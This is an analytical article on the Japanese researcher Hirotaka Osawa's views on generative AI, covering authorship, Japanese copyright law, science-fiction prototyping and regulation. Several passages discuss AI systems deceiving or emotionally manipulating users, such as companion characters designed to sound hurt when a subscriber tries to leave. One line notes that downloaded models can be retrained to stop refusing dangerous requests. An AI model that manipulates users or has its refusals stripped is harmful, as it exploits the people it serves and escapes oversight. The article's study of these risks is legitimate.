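# Hirotaka Osawa on generative AI and society

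## Osawa's field, his roles and the texts in which he discusses generative AI

Hirotaka Osawa (大澤博隆) is a Japanese engineer who studies how people relate to robots, on-screen characters and other machines that seem to have intentions. He is a professor at Keio University in Tokyo, and from 2022 to 2024 he was president of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan (SFWJ, 日本SF作家クラブ). During his term, ChatGPT appeared and drew public attention to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in large amounts of existing material. Osawa has since written and spoken about what such systems mean for authors, how far anyone can regulate them, how they deceive people, and how people might live with them.

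### Career and posts

Osawa earned his degrees at Keio University, completing a doctorate in engineering in 2009. After research fellowships and a stay at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he became an assistant professor at the University of Tsukuba in 2013. He returned to Keio as an associate professor in April 2022. These details come from *想像力* ("Imagination", 2025), an issue of the Keio science faculty's bulletin, and from the profile in *Rewriting Unreasonable Reality into "Your Own World"* (2026), an interview on the university's website. He became a professor in April 2026.

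His research has three strands. He began by attaching eyes and hands to shredders and printers, because people readily see an object with eye-like marks as alive. In 2017 he presented AgencyGlass, glasses that display animated eyes, for people with impaired sight. A camera detects the other person's face and gaze, and the animated eyes move to meet them, while the glasses vibrate to indicate which way the wearer should turn. The device makes the conversation less awkward for the other person but doesn't improve the wearer's sight.

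The second strand is social intelligence, the ability to work out what others intend and act on it, which Osawa studies through games. In Werewolf, a party game, some players conceal who they are while the rest try to expose them by talking. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players cannot see their own cards and have to infer them from what their partners do. Osawa had long studied machine deception by the time chatbots made it a public worry. The Japanese researcher directory researchmap dates his Werewolf project with colleagues from several universities to April 2013, and lists a 2016 book from the group on AI that deceives, detects deceit and persuades.

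Osawa's third area of work is science fiction. Between 2018 and 2021 he led a study of how the genre had influenced the development of AI. *想像力のアップデート* ("Updating the imagination", 2019), a project page from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder, describes the study's aims. He joined the SFWJ in 2019 and its board in 2020, and in 2022 became its first president who was not a professional writer. Keio University's researcher database lists October 2022 as the start of his presidency, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

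In January 2024 Keio set up its Science Fiction Research and Development / Implementation Center with Osawa as director, and in April 2024 he became head of the imagination and social intelligence unit in the university's Generative AI Lab. He also leads a publicly funded project on "imagination studies" for a post-human society, which runs until March 2030. Osawa recommends science fiction as a way of thinking about technology. His centre and several of his grants exist to study that method, so he is not a neutral judge of it, though that doesn't make him wrong.

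### Human-agent interaction

Osawa (2024) gives the fullest account of his discipline, human-agent interaction (HAI), in *From Artificial Agent Research to Narrative Application Research*, an essay published in August 2024 in the Keio magazine *Mita Hyoron*. He describes HAI as the study and design of relations between people and social agents, which are artificial things that behave as if they had intentions, much as a person or an animal does. A social agent can be a robot, a voice or a character on a screen. Osawa writes that HAI "adjusts people's imagination toward social agents" and looks for uses that benefit people.

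This definition depends on the observer. For example, an HAI researcher designing a pet robot's emotions asks what the owner thinks the robot is feeling, and designs for that. The researcher doesn't have to settle what goes on inside the robot or whether it feels anything, because the owner's response can be studied either way.

Osawa had experimental reasons for this approach. In Keio University's *The Power of Imagination* (2025), the English version of the bulletin, he recalls tests in which household appliances explained their own use. Users' eye movements indicated that they understood identical speech differently depending on the character attached to the machine. In a 2026 interview for Keio University, he similarly said that listeners' understanding and empathy differed greatly for the same audio, depending on whether they felt some familiarity with the machine. Neither interview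 gives the number of participants or the size of the effect, so they are more useful as an explanation of his approach than as evidence for it.

Osawa describes the field most bluntly in the *Mita Hyoron* essay, where he writes that HAI could be called research into "deceiving artificial objects as if they have intentions". The English is garbled, since it is the person who is deceived into treating an object as though it meant something by what it does. Osawa calls this deception essential to the work, and describes HAI as the design of a "fiction within the user". This is an unusual starting point for a commentator on AI. HAI researchers create false impressions of a mind as part of their work, so he cannot take the easy position that a machine should never give such an impression. Osawa gives no test in the essay for telling a welcome fiction from a harmful one.

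His example is Primo Puel, a stuffed doll that the toy company Bandai released in 1999. Sensors in various parts of its body detected touch, and the doll responded with certain words. Osawa says it barely counted as AI, yet Bandai sold more than a million, mainly to middle-aged and older women, and the doll was also used in nursing care. It came with a backstory in which Primo Puel was an alien from a small star who existed to heal people's hearts. Osawa does not rate the story highly as literature, but it was meant to establish a relationship with the buyer, who could then hear the doll's few stock phrases as the words of a visitor with a purpose and a character.

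The doll shows that people can form an attachment to a machine with hardly any intelligence, so technical sophistication is not a precondition. It is weaker evidence for the effect of the backstory, because sales figures cannot separate that effect from those of the doll's looks, voice or price, and Osawa cites no comparison with a similar doll that had no story. The sales also do not show whether buyers were less lonely a year later.

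In this field, generative AI is one more kind of social agent. Keio University's *Human-Agent Interaction and Imagination Expanding Society* (2025), a page about his laboratory, lists dialogue systems built on generative AI alongside robots, on-screen characters and social-media bots. People see such systems as more than tools and come to expect, knowingly or not, to interact with them as they do with other people. Osawa therefore wants his laboratory's agents to extend what a group can do, whereas research on human augmentation tries to extend what one person can carry or calculate. These agents include what he calls catalytic agents, whose presence prompts people to help, teach or talk to one another.

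In the software business, an AI agent is a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself. Yuko Hiratsuka, who wrote the bulletin for Keio University, cites the spread of such programs in companies as a reason HAI matters more than it did. But this meaning of "agent" only partly overlaps with Osawa's. A program that sorts invoices overnight without anyone noticing is an agent in the commercial sense but hardly one in Osawa's, while Primo Puel is an agent in his sense but hardly one in the commercial sense.

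Osawa argues that stories and agents used to belong to separate branches of research because a story was a fixed text, while an agent was a device that reacted. Video games brought them together, since designing a non-player character and designing a virtual agent now call for similar techniques. Stories and agents also both lead people to act by stirring their imagination, and his interest in storytelling as a practical method comes from that parallel.

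### Science-fiction prototyping

The method is a workshop. In a report on a feasibility study that ran from October 2021 to March 2022, Osawa, in *責任ある研究とイノベーションを促進する SF プロトタイピング手法の企画調査*, a title that refers to science-fiction prototyping for responsible research and innovation, defines it as joint work by experts and writers. Put together with his later descriptions, it goes roughly like this:

1. Science-fiction writers sit down with specialists, or with staff of the company or institution that has a decision to make.
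2. The group imagines a future society and turns it into a story. It borrows the genre's techniques for describing technology, for making readers feel with a character and for building a plot, and it has to take the technology's problems into account.
3. Participants then reason backwards from the story to the present. What would have to happen for this world to come about, and which rules or moral assumptions would have to change?
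4. They use the answers to form a shared vision, and to identify problems that they had not seen before.

Step three distinguishes the method from forecasting. Forecasters work out which problems present conditions will lead to, while prototyping starts with a future and looks for the route to it from the present, a procedure planners call backcasting. In an invented example, forecasters at a household robot maker might extend current sales and component prices by ten years. A prototyping group might instead write about a family whose robot has been with the children longer than their stepfather has, and then ask who should be able to erase its memory, a question that sales projections would not lead to.

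Osawa insists that the result is not a prediction. In *What will the future relationship between social systems and AI be like?*, a conversation with the electronics company Hitachi, he called the future something people create together and recommended that they say how they want it to be instead of guessing how it might turn out. In the *Mita Hyoron* essay, he also explains why science fiction still looks prophetic. He says stories help form the visions people pursue, and some works are later credited, welcome or not, with foreseeing the outcome.

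He also values the process above the finished story. An earlier part of the conversation with Hitachi includes the argument that a story gives people from different fields something to discuss together, when they often lack a common language and the balance of power keeps some of them from speaking freely. That is plausible, though including a professional novelist creates a new imbalance of power.

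A method that does not claim to predict the future is hard to test, because inaccurate predictions don't count against it. One test would be to compare the workshops with ordinary planning meetings and see whether participants found problems that the meetings missed. Testing whether firms make better decisions afterwards would be harder. Osawa's group has done some work on the workshop process. Keio University's database lists a December 2023 paper, with Osawa among its authors, that analyses what participants said in workshops of this kind.

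The method has meanwhile come to use generative AI as a tool. Gunma Prefecture's notice *生成ＡＩを使って未来を考えるイベントを実施します* (2023) announced events for thinking about the future with generative AI, including a day for high-school students on 16 September 2023. The students would hear a talk by a science-fiction writer and then write short science fiction with the help of generative AI. Osawa was to be one of the teachers. By 2025 he was asking in the bulletin how far machines could help people build such visions, or even replace them.

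### The texts and their provenance

Five texts set out Osawa's views on generative AI, or their background, at some length. Two date from during or close to his presidency: the SFWJ's recommendations of 14 October 2023 to users, operators, lawmakers and developers, and Huawei's English-language interview *AI will inspire sci-fi writers, not replace them*. The other three are the Keio publications of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

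| Text | Date | Original language | Publisher | Who is speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 recommendations | 14 October 2023 | Japanese | SFWJ | The association, with Osawa as president |
| Interview in *Transform*, Huawei | Undated; probably around December 2023 | English | Huawei | Osawa for himself, under his Keio and SFWJ titles |
| Essay in *Mita Hyoron*, Osawa | 5 August 2024 | Japanese | Keio University | Osawa for himself, and as director when he describes the centre's aims |
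| Faculty bulletin no. 44, Keio University | October 2025 | Japanese | Keio's science faculty | Osawa for himself, in an interview and a signed column; a staff writer elsewhere |
| Keio FUTURE interview, Keio University | 18 May 2026 | Japanese | Keio University | Osawa for himself, through an interviewer |

The recommendations are a collective text that the association agreed to publish under Osawa, so individual statements in them may not be his own opinion.

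The *Transform* interview contains his most direct remarks on regulation, but its publisher, the Chinese technology company Huawei, develops AI and so has an interest in the subject. Huawei describes *Transform* as its "thought-leadership magazine". At the World Science Fiction Convention in Chengdu in October 2023, Huawei hosted a salon on science fiction and science fact, where it gave out prizes in an AI competition on the theme of creativity (Huawei, 2023). A headline to the effect that AI will not replace writers suits such a company. Still, the magazine was evidently willing to print criticism. The same issue has a conversation with the novelist Nnedi Okorafor, Huawei's *Will society make the best use of AI?*, in which she calls AI overhyped and predicts that guardrails will not bind people with power and money. The interview with Osawa is also hard to interpret, because his answers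 are only a few sentences each, in English that is sometimes hard to follow, and their meaning can depend heavily on one loosely chosen word.

Issue 12, which contains the interview, came out between late October 2023 and August 2024. It cannot be earlier because it also contains the Okorafor conversation, which took place at the Chengdu convention, and it cannot be later because issue 15.5, Huawei's *Intelligent Energy & Resources* (2024), came out in August 2024. Huawei's *Science fiction puts a human perspective on advancing technology* (2023), which has two more interviews from Chengdu, is dated December 2023. The SFWJ presented its statement on generative AI at the Chengdu convention, and Osawa's pictures in the faculty bulletin include a photograph of the occasion. He quite possibly spoke to Huawei on that trip, within weeks of the recommendations.

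The Keio texts have a different weakness, in that a university seldom challenges its own professors. Two of them were also written by other people. Hiratsuka wrote up the 2025 bulletin. Nasuka Yamamoto conducted and wrote the 2026 interview, and Toru Tamakawa, editor-in-chief of the *Asahi Shimbun*'s online magazine GLOBE+, put it together. Both pieces mix quotation and paraphrase, and only the quotations can safely be treated as Osawa's wording. Translation takes the English versions further from what he said. The bulletin's English version is not a line-by-line translation, since it includes a remark about users' eye movements that is missing from the printed Japanese interview.

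The Hitachi conversation predates ChatGPT, which makes it a useful baseline. It is also undated, but it introduces Osawa as an assistant professor at Tsukuba and credits him with a book published in August 2021, so it dates from around then or the months before his move in April 2022. Hitachi published it, and its host said the company wanted to use science-fiction prototyping in its own research.

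Independent outlets have also covered Osawa. Keio University's *Media Coverage* lists pieces in the national daily *Yomiuri Shimbun* in June 2023 and April 2024, and one in the regional paper *Jomo News* in December 2023. It also lists a July 2023 piece on the website Morikatron AI Lab about whether science fiction and AI can help people break out of everyday thinking. In English, *Hal-Con 2023* (2023), a report in the American science-fiction magazine *Locus*, mentions his panel with the manga artist Tetsuya Imai at a convention in Kawasaki in April 2023, six months before the SFWJ issued its recommendations.

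## The 2023 writers' recommendations and the question of authorship

When the SFWJ published its recommendations on generative AI on 14 October 2023, creators in Japan had been worrying about the technology for months. In May, nearly 27,000 illustrators, photographers, writers and others answered an online survey. The Japan Times (2023) reported that 93.8% of them feared copyright infringement, that 58.5%, or more than 15,000 people, feared for their jobs, and that some had already lost contracts. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so the percentages probably overstate concern among creators as a whole.

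The Japanese science-fiction label Kaguya also responded with a statement, *AIの使用について* ("On the use of AI"), on 28 June 2023. Its editors admitted that they did not know where AI and fiction were heading. They noted that Japanese law generally lets AI developers analyse works without permission, but argued that this did not excuse anyone from the ethical debate.

### What the writers asked for

The recommendations are a collective text, not Osawa's personal statement, and they begin by welcoming AI. According to the summary on atwiki, a user-edited site that logs creative organisations' statements on AI, the writers said that AI helps people create when they use it properly. The association had supported AI development by supplying its members' works as data and through publicity. It hoped AI would widen creative activity without infringing anyone's rights, and it defended people's right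 to build AI, use it and enjoy what it produces.

The writers' main complaint was that nobody could show how the data in a generative system had contributed to a particular output. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model, and each text changes numbers that countless other texts also change. The finished model holds no record of which story influenced which sentence. Someone who asks it for a ghost story may therefore publish something too close to a story they have never read. The writers argued that until developers fundamentally solved this problem, people should use generative AI more cautiously than earlier creative tools, whether for writing, translating, acting, editing or criticism.

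The SFWJ then asked users to understand this limit and to make sure, before publishing, that the output doesn't infringe anyone's rights under existing law. It asked operators of AI services to help set up ways to protect authors' dignity and rights. It asked lawmakers and officials in every country to consider how to protect the creative industries from infringement, price-cutting that uses AI as an excuse, training on unpublished works, and worse contract terms. Finally, it asked developers and researchers to remove the technical limit.

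The request to users is hard to reconcile with the complaint, because if nobody can trace an output to its sources, users cannot be sure it contains nothing copied. A web search may turn up a copied paragraph, but it won't find a plot taken from an out-of-print magazine. As for the request to developers, even a perfect measure of contribution would not settle what anyone owes. If ten thousand ghost stories each contributed 0.01 per cent to a new one, somebody would still have to decide whether that required permission, a fee or nothing.

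The SFWJ was moderate by the standards of 2023. In June, the Japan Actors Union had recommended that developers train only on works whose authors had agreed, and on 30 October the newspaper publishers' association called for a change in the law. The science-fiction writers asked for protective measures without specifying any, and much of their legal argument was about how far existing law already went.

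### Article 30-4 and the case of one novelist

That law is Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act. It lets people use a work without the author's permission if they do not aim to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, or to let others enjoy them. "Enjoyment" means roughly what a reader gets from a novel. A company that runs a million novels through a program to extract patterns of language isn't enjoying them in that sense, so it normally needs no permission, even if it is doing this for profit. The exemption does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

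The SFWJ stressed both limits. In its reading, developers need permission when they aim to enjoy the essential features of an author's expression, and the proviso may require permission even when that is not their aim.

In a hypothetical case, a start-up fine-tunes a general language model on a living novelist's forty published stories, then sells subscribers new stories in her style. Does it need her permission?

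The result of the enjoyment test depends on the start-up's purpose. If it wants subscribers to get her sentences, or recognisable versions of her scenes, then enjoyment is part of the purpose and the exemption fails. If it wants only her short chapters, her dry jokes and her habit of giving engineers bad endings, it can argue that it has taken only what any human imitator may take, because copyright protects expression but not style.

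Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs addressed this kind of training in guidance issued in March 2024. According to 論点マップ's *生成AIによる著作物の無断学習を法律で規制すべきか*, an AI-generated overview of the debate, training meant to reproduce a particular creator's style may need permission under the guidance. The overview's notes on the political parties refer instead to a creator's *expression*. That wording fits copyright law better, but it is worse for the novelist, who has to show that the start-up meant to reproduce more than her style.

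Under the proviso, she can also argue that the service causes unreasonable harm, because subscribers who can have a new story in her style every evening may stop buying her books. The start-up will reply that novelists have always had imitators, and that losing readers to a rival with a similar style has never counted as harm to copyright. Her best answer is that no human imitator could write hundreds of stories a week. That argument is reasonable, but it stretches the idea of harm well beyond copying.

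Even if the training was lawful, publishing the results may not be. If one of the new stories closely resembles one of hers and derives from it, whoever publishes it infringes her copyright. She is better placed than most authors to show derivation, because the start-up can hardly deny that its model learned from her work. The SFWJ's technical complaint therefore matters less here than it would with a general chatbot, where she might struggle to show that the developer had used her stories.

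### Where the law stands in 2026

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed an AI Promotion Act in May 2025, but 論点マップ notes that it contains no provision directly restricting training on works without permission. The government has since turned to a voluntary code. On 18 August 2026 an expert panel approved principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI, to make them more open about what they do. *Shimbun Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, objected that the code had no legal force or penalties.

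Companies could file their disclosures from 26 October. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社*, reported that five did so on the first day, including Google and SB Intuitions. Anyone can read the filings, but the government office that receives them does not review them. Google and ABEJA, another of the five, also said they would not answer rights holders who ask about individual web addresses, so an author cannot find out by asking them whether they trained on her website. Even if they did answer, she would not learn how much her work had contributed to any particular output, which was the SFWJ's complaint three years earlier.

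Copyright reform does not look imminent. The Agency for Cultural Affairs (文化庁) published agendas for its copyright policy subcommittee in August and November 2026 that list hearings on piracy, though the August meeting was also due to discuss the topics for the term. Publishers have themselves acted on one of the SFWJ's worries. In autumn 2026 the Japan Book Publishers Association released a model publishing contract that covers AI, according to Ryo Takano's weekly publishing round-up for HON.jp (2026).

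### Osawa's defence of authors

Osawa's own argument is more about literature than law. In the Huawei interview, which probably dates from the same autumn as the recommendations, he was asked whether readers would still need human authors. He conceded that AI might be able to generate science fiction, but said people generally want literature by humans because writing it "is a form of human-to-human communication". He thinks AI can help with the work but cannot replace what an author thinks or the story an author imagines.

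One claim here is about readers' preferences, and Osawa gives no evidence for it. The other is about what fiction is, and it would hold even if most readers stopped caring.

Osawa uses "replace" to refer to what readers receive from an author, so his argument offers little reassurance about the SFWJ's fears of price-cutting and worse contracts, which depend on who gets the commission. Two Japanese screenwriters' organisations declared in November 2023 that AI could not take a screenwriter's place, but also asked producers not to force writers to use it. They had reason to ask, because a producer can agree that no machine does what a screenwriter does and still choose not to hire one. According to atwiki, a survey of creators by Britain's Society of Authors found that a third of translators and a quarter of illustrators were losing work to AI.

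### Democratised skill and unsettled rights

In the August 2024 essay, Osawa looked at the same change from the perspective of people who are not professional authors. He expected generative AI to make creative skill more democratic, but acknowledged a strong backlash from some creators whose works developers had used for training. He presumably means the skill of turning an idea for a story into a written one.

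Four weeks before the SFWJ issued its recommendations, Osawa had planned a small practical trial, a workshop in Gunma on writing short science fiction with generative AI. According to Gunma Prefecture's notice, there were places for twenty high-school pupils, who would write in groups with help from university students. Osawa's fellow teacher was Sayo Onoda, a science-fiction writer and software engineer, and three research projects organised the event with the prefecture. The plan shows that Osawa meant to introduce the tool with a human author in the room and other pupils to argue with about the plot, but it doesn't show whether the pupils wrote anything they could not have written unaided.

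In *生成AIによる創作で「文化」が変わる* ("Creation with generative AI will change 'culture'"), a paper for the Tokyo Foundation, Fujita argues that AI lets people turn memories, daydreams and the lives they did not choose into novels, songs or films that only they or a few others need. This is democratisation in a plain sense, because people who could not make such things now can. It fits less well with Osawa's defence of authors, because a story may do good to the person who generates it without reaching another human.

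Osawa also argues that the line between author and reader is blurring. Modern publishing gave authors a privileged position and sold their stories to a large audience. On social networks anyone can publish, and readers reward writers with praise as well as money. Osawa calls this, in a sense, "the restoration of narrative as communication". He attributes it to the network and treats AI as an addition, but the two may have different effects. A reader who posts a sequel to a favourite story is addressing its author and other fans, but can have a model generate the next chapter without addressing anybody.

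His last point concerns moral rights, an author's personal rights in a work, such as the right to be named and to object to changes. Japanese law defines a work as a creative expression of thoughts or feelings. Osawa says people have traditionally seen stories this way, and that automating the process interferes with the creativity on which their protection rests. He does not develop the point further, but lists the attribution of works among the problems his centre should help with.

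One difficulty is deciding who, if anyone, is the author of a generated text. Clifford Chance's *Japanese Law Issues Surrounding Generative AI* (2023), a law firm's guide, states that copyright generally requires creative input from a human. The Gunma pupils would probably have had a claim to a premise they had thought up and worked out in detail, and a weaker one to sentences they had merely accepted. KTV's *「人類皆殺しにしかねない」元開発者が警鐘のAI* (2026), a Japanese television report on the dangers of AI, covers a lawsuit that raises the same issue for pictures. An Osaka company is suing a hair salon for 26 million yen, alleging that the salon used AI to rework one of the company's AI-made images of hair models. The salon's lawyers reply that any likeness is a coincidence and that an AI-made image has no copyright. Ryo Shimanami, a law professor who works on AI and copyright in an Agency for Cultural Affairs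 subcommittee, also appears in the report and thinks such cases call the basis of modern copyright law into question.

A right to be named is of little use to authors whose works trained the model if nobody can tell whose name belongs on a given output.

### When readers cannot tell who wrote a text

KTV reported that entries to the Hayakawa SF Contest more than doubled in 2026 and passed 1,000 for the first time. The suspected cause is the spread of generative AI. Hayakawa, the publisher that runs the contest, lets writers use AI if they take responsibility for it, but plans to limit each person to one entry because it fears the judges will not keep up.

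Suppose a story moves a reader who believes a person wrote it, when a machine did. If communication must pass between two people, none took place, just as a forged letter from a friend is not a message from the friend, however good the forgery. Osawa's claim holds under this definition, but the reader can't tell from the page whether it applies.

Communication might instead be the experience of being spoken to. In that case, the machine's story provides it, and Osawa's own research helps to explain how. Owners of the Primo Puel doll could hear a handful of stock phrases as the speech of a visitor from a small star. Because Osawa's work involves designing the "fiction within the user", he can't easily dismiss the reader's experience as worthless just because no person was speaking through the story.

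The first reading serves his argument better, but readers then need evidence from outside the text. Writers' organisations have started to supply some. The American Authors Guild offers a "Human Authored" certification mark, and Anna Ganley (2026), in *CEO Blog*, called on behalf of Britain's Society of Authors for common standards on the use of generative AI across publishing. Such labels are only as reliable as the declarations and checks behind them. The speculative-fiction publisher IFWG Publishing says in *A Public Announcement Concerning Generative AI* (2026) that its editors can "palpably see" machine-written submissions increasing, but spotting them by eye is no substitute for labels because editors cannot count the ones they fail to recognise.

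Many texts will have mixed origins. KTV filmed the writer Kamome Ashizawa, who won a prize four years ago for a story made with AI. Ashizawa asks a model for three concepts, picks one, has the model devise the world and the characters, and gets a finished story in ten to twenty minutes. Ashizawa then uses the model to revise it. Ashizawa wrote and submitted a hundred stories this way in three weeks, partly to warn prize organisers of what was coming. The warning was certainly communication between humans, but the number of stories conveyed it, and nobody had to read one to understand it. Whether any single story counts as such communication depends on how much of Ashizawa's thinking is in it, so Osawa's distinction between helping an author and replacing one looks more like a matter of degree.

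### American writers' bodies

American science-fiction organisations have found it harder than the SFWJ to welcome AI. At first, the board of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) was cautious, saying in its *Current Statement on AI/ML Use* (June 2023) that there was much to learn and hesitating to give advice. On 30 October, two weeks after the SFWJ's recommendations, SFWA wrote to the US Copyright Office about "known damage to fiction marketplaces" and the threat to authors' copyrights, while acknowledging a wide range of opinion among its community. A Japanese news headline about the letter, listed on atwiki, describes AI training as an abuse of writers' generosity. The SFWJ, by contrast, had written as an organisation that willingly gave works to AI developers.

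Two years later, the range of opinion led to a dispute over SFWA's Nebula awards. According to terribleminds (2025), a blog whose author sided with the protesters, SFWA announced that some AI use would not disqualify a book. It withdrew the policy after an outcry and opened a survey on AI in writing and publishing. The board reported back the following January in SFWA's *Updates from the Board on AI* (2026), and the association's 2023 statement now carries a notice that it is being revised because of the changes to the Nebula rules.

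Members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Poetry Association (SFPA) voted on the matter in May 2024. The association will not publish work created with a generative tool, "either wholly or in part", and such work cannot win its awards. According to the SFPA's statement, 168 people voted, with 69% supporting a complete ban and 25% a limited one. Only about 116 people therefore backed the complete ban, but the rule is much clearer than anything in the Japanese text. It would make a group story from the Gunma workshop ineligible even if the pupils had thought of every scene themselves. The SFWJ would have asked the pupils only to make sure, before publishing, that the story infringed nobody's rights.

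## The interview on regulation, and the fear of AI revolt

In its recommendations, the SFWJ looked to lawmakers for help. Osawa, speaking for himself in an interview with Huawei, expected far less of the law. When asked whether he would like to see strict controls on AI's future development, he said strict control was impossible.

### Why Osawa thinks strict control is impossible

His argument takes up only a few sentences of the interview, and the reader has to supply one step. It goes roughly like this:

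1. Nuclear power and biotechnology need controls.
2. Governments can control them because the work depends on rare materials, special equipment or licensed sites. Osawa leaves this unsaid, but his contrast with AI depends on it.
3. AI runs on ordinary computers, including the ones people have at home.
4. Nobody can therefore control it strictly.
5. What people can do is learn to use it well, and to notice when it is working on them.

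Osawa says that nuclear power needs controls and that nobody can control AI, but he never says whether AI would need strict controls if they were possible. Biotechnology is also an awkward example for him, because small laboratories can do much of it and governments still regulate it.

The third step of Osawa's argument is true of running a finished model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can then run the model where neither the developer nor a regulator can see it, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Once people have copies, no law can recall them. Capable models of this kind are freely available in 2026.

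But the interviewer had asked about development, and training the strongest models takes many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and belong to a few companies. The European Union's AI Act relies on this concentration. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. A good home graphics card, at a hundred trillion operations a second, would need over three thousand years to do that many. Such a threshold covers fewer models of a given ability as developers learn to train them with less computation, and a regulator who wants to keep a model off home computers has to act before anyone publishes the weights. Even so, the rule applies during development, when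 control is feasible.

Nor does the fifth step follow from the fourth. No government can stop every driver from speeding, but speed limits still save lives.

Ryo Ogawa (2024), in the University of Tokyo working paper *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望*, interviewed Japanese businesses about AI regulation and studied citizens' views through group interviews and a survey. Businesses and citizens both widely accepted the principle that regulation should become stricter as the risk rises. The European law follows this principle, banning some systems and setting requirements for high-risk ones, whereas Japan has relied mainly on guidelines for businesses.

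The bill that became Japan's AI Promotion Act reached the Diet on 28 February 2025, as Hiromitsu Takagi (2025) noted in his blog post *日本版 AI Act 法案を生成AIが盛大にディスる*. The Act lets the government investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but it sets no fines. It avoids strict control, which is close to what Osawa told Huawei. Osawa asks for more openness than Japan does, because he wants companies to be obliged to provide it, and the copyright code of August 2026 is voluntary.

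### Company duties and the "right" to be deceived

Osawa told the interviewer that people need to control AI themselves, "but not through rules or strict regulations". The interviewer asked whether he wanted no regulation at all, even for companies such as Huawei. He replied that companies do need regulation, so that they warn people about psychological as well as physical risks, including the risk of relying on AI too much. He also said that the law or some other authority (he didn't say which) should require every company to be open about the technology it uses.

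The two answers are compatible if Osawa objects to rules about which AI people may build or run but accepts rules about what companies must tell them. His use of the word "strict" supports that reading. But the second answer weakens the argument for the first. Governments can't enforce a ban or a warning law against someone running a downloaded model at home, but they can enforce a warning law against a company, and could enforce a stricter law too. If Osawa accepts that governments can make companies warn people, his argument about home computers doesn't show that they couldn't make the same companies test their models.

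In the same reply he says that some technology might deceive people "for dark purposes", but that some people have a "right" to be deceived. The quotation marks around "right" are in the published interview. He seems to mean that people should be free to enjoy an illusion that does them good, and is probably not proposing a legal right. The idea comes naturally to an HAI researcher. A ban on every machine that gives a false impression of having a mind would have taken Primo Puel away from its owners, though most of them presumably knew that the doll did not really come from a star.

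On this reading, the warnings make the deception acceptable. A widow who talks to a companion she knows is a program has chosen the fiction, while a man who sends money to a fraudster's chatbot, believing it is his girlfriend, has not. Osawa gives no examples, and there are harder cases between these two. Someone with dementia may forget the warning within hours. A lonely subscriber may remember it and still keep paying because the company has designed the character to sound hurt whenever he tries to leave. Although he has been told the truth, it would be odd to say that the company is respecting his right to be deceived.

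Osawa says that "all humans" bear responsibility. In practice, this gives companies a duty to warn users and users a duty to heed the warnings. He doesn't say who should compensate a user who is harmed after being warned, or what a developer owes the public after publishing a model's weights. Although Osawa doesn't draw this conclusion, if everyone is responsible, a company that has issued a warning can argue that the rest is up to the customer.

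### Whether it helps to know that it is a machine

Osawa told Huawei that AI is very good at persuading people, and so can deceive them, but that people who are "smarter and more aware" can realise it is only a machine trying to attract them. Experiments can test part of this. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert wrote it, and told a third nothing about the author.

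The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds. Gallegos and colleagues found similar results regardless of participants' education, age or previous experience with AI.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that knowing a message came from an AI is enough to resist its persuasion. It is only a partial test of Osawa's remedy, because a label teaches people much less than an education would, and reading a message about college sport is unlike talking with an AI companion for months. People may also have changed their minds because the message contained a good argument, which would not mean they were deceived.

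In the English version of the faculty bulletin, Keio University quotes Osawa on Robovie, a research robot in the laboratory he joined as a student. If someone held out their arms and asked for a hug, it would come over and say "I love you!" Osawa knew how the mechanism worked, but was deeply moved anyway. His case for teaching people about AI would be stronger if he explained what the knowledge is supposed to change. Knowing how a machine works might not weaken the feeling, but it could still stop someone from handing over their savings because of that feeling.

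Education also helps only when the machine has to persuade somebody. In *生成AIのセキュリティをめぐる議論の現在*, an overview of AI security, the lawyer Izumi Hayashi (2026) reports that many consider autonomous AI agents the biggest security threat of the year. These programs move between computer systems, make decisions in real time and handle confidential data on a large scale. One of them could expose a hospital's records without deceiving any patients, so making patients more aware would not prevent it. Osawa's advice doesn't cover such programs because he was speaking about chatbots and characters, although the term "AI" in his conclusion includes them.

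### The project on AI and science fiction

In his interview with Huawei, Osawa describes the danger as a machine that charms people. He doesn't mention machines that rebel, though he had recently led a JST-funded project on stories about AI, including those that made the fear of revolt familiar. The project ran from October 2018 to March 2022. According to its final report, his team surveyed AI characters in fiction, interviewed ten researchers about science fiction's influence on them, and tried science-fiction prototyping with new recruits at the Mitsubishi Research Institute. Osawa also planned to examine how an intelligence beyond the human level might arise and affect society, so he didn't think the subject too fanciful to study.

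The project began with Osawa's complaint that engineers praised science fiction and borrowed its ideas without considering the plots those ideas had served or the social problems behind them. One of his examples is the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence advances beyond human control or understanding. He cites the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who argues that the futurist Ray Kurzweil took the idea uncritically from the novelist Vernor Vinge and so encouraged prejudice and hype. In *Envisioning Future of Artificial Intelligence with Science Fiction*, Osawa, Hase and colleagues (2020) argued that each story reflects the values of its time, so engineers should examine its context before using it as a guide to the future.

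### How the map of AI characters works

The survey produced a statistical map, which Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues published in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022). Experts recruited through the SFWJ chose 115 AI characters from works dated between 1912 and 2019. The paper mentions seven experts, while the project's report for fiscal 2019 names ten who were to supply the reviews. The experts were asked to cover different periods and media, to include works with social impact or unusual ideas, and to prefer the original when several characters were alike. Of the works, 55 first appeared in Japan and 52 in the United States, and 93 were novels.

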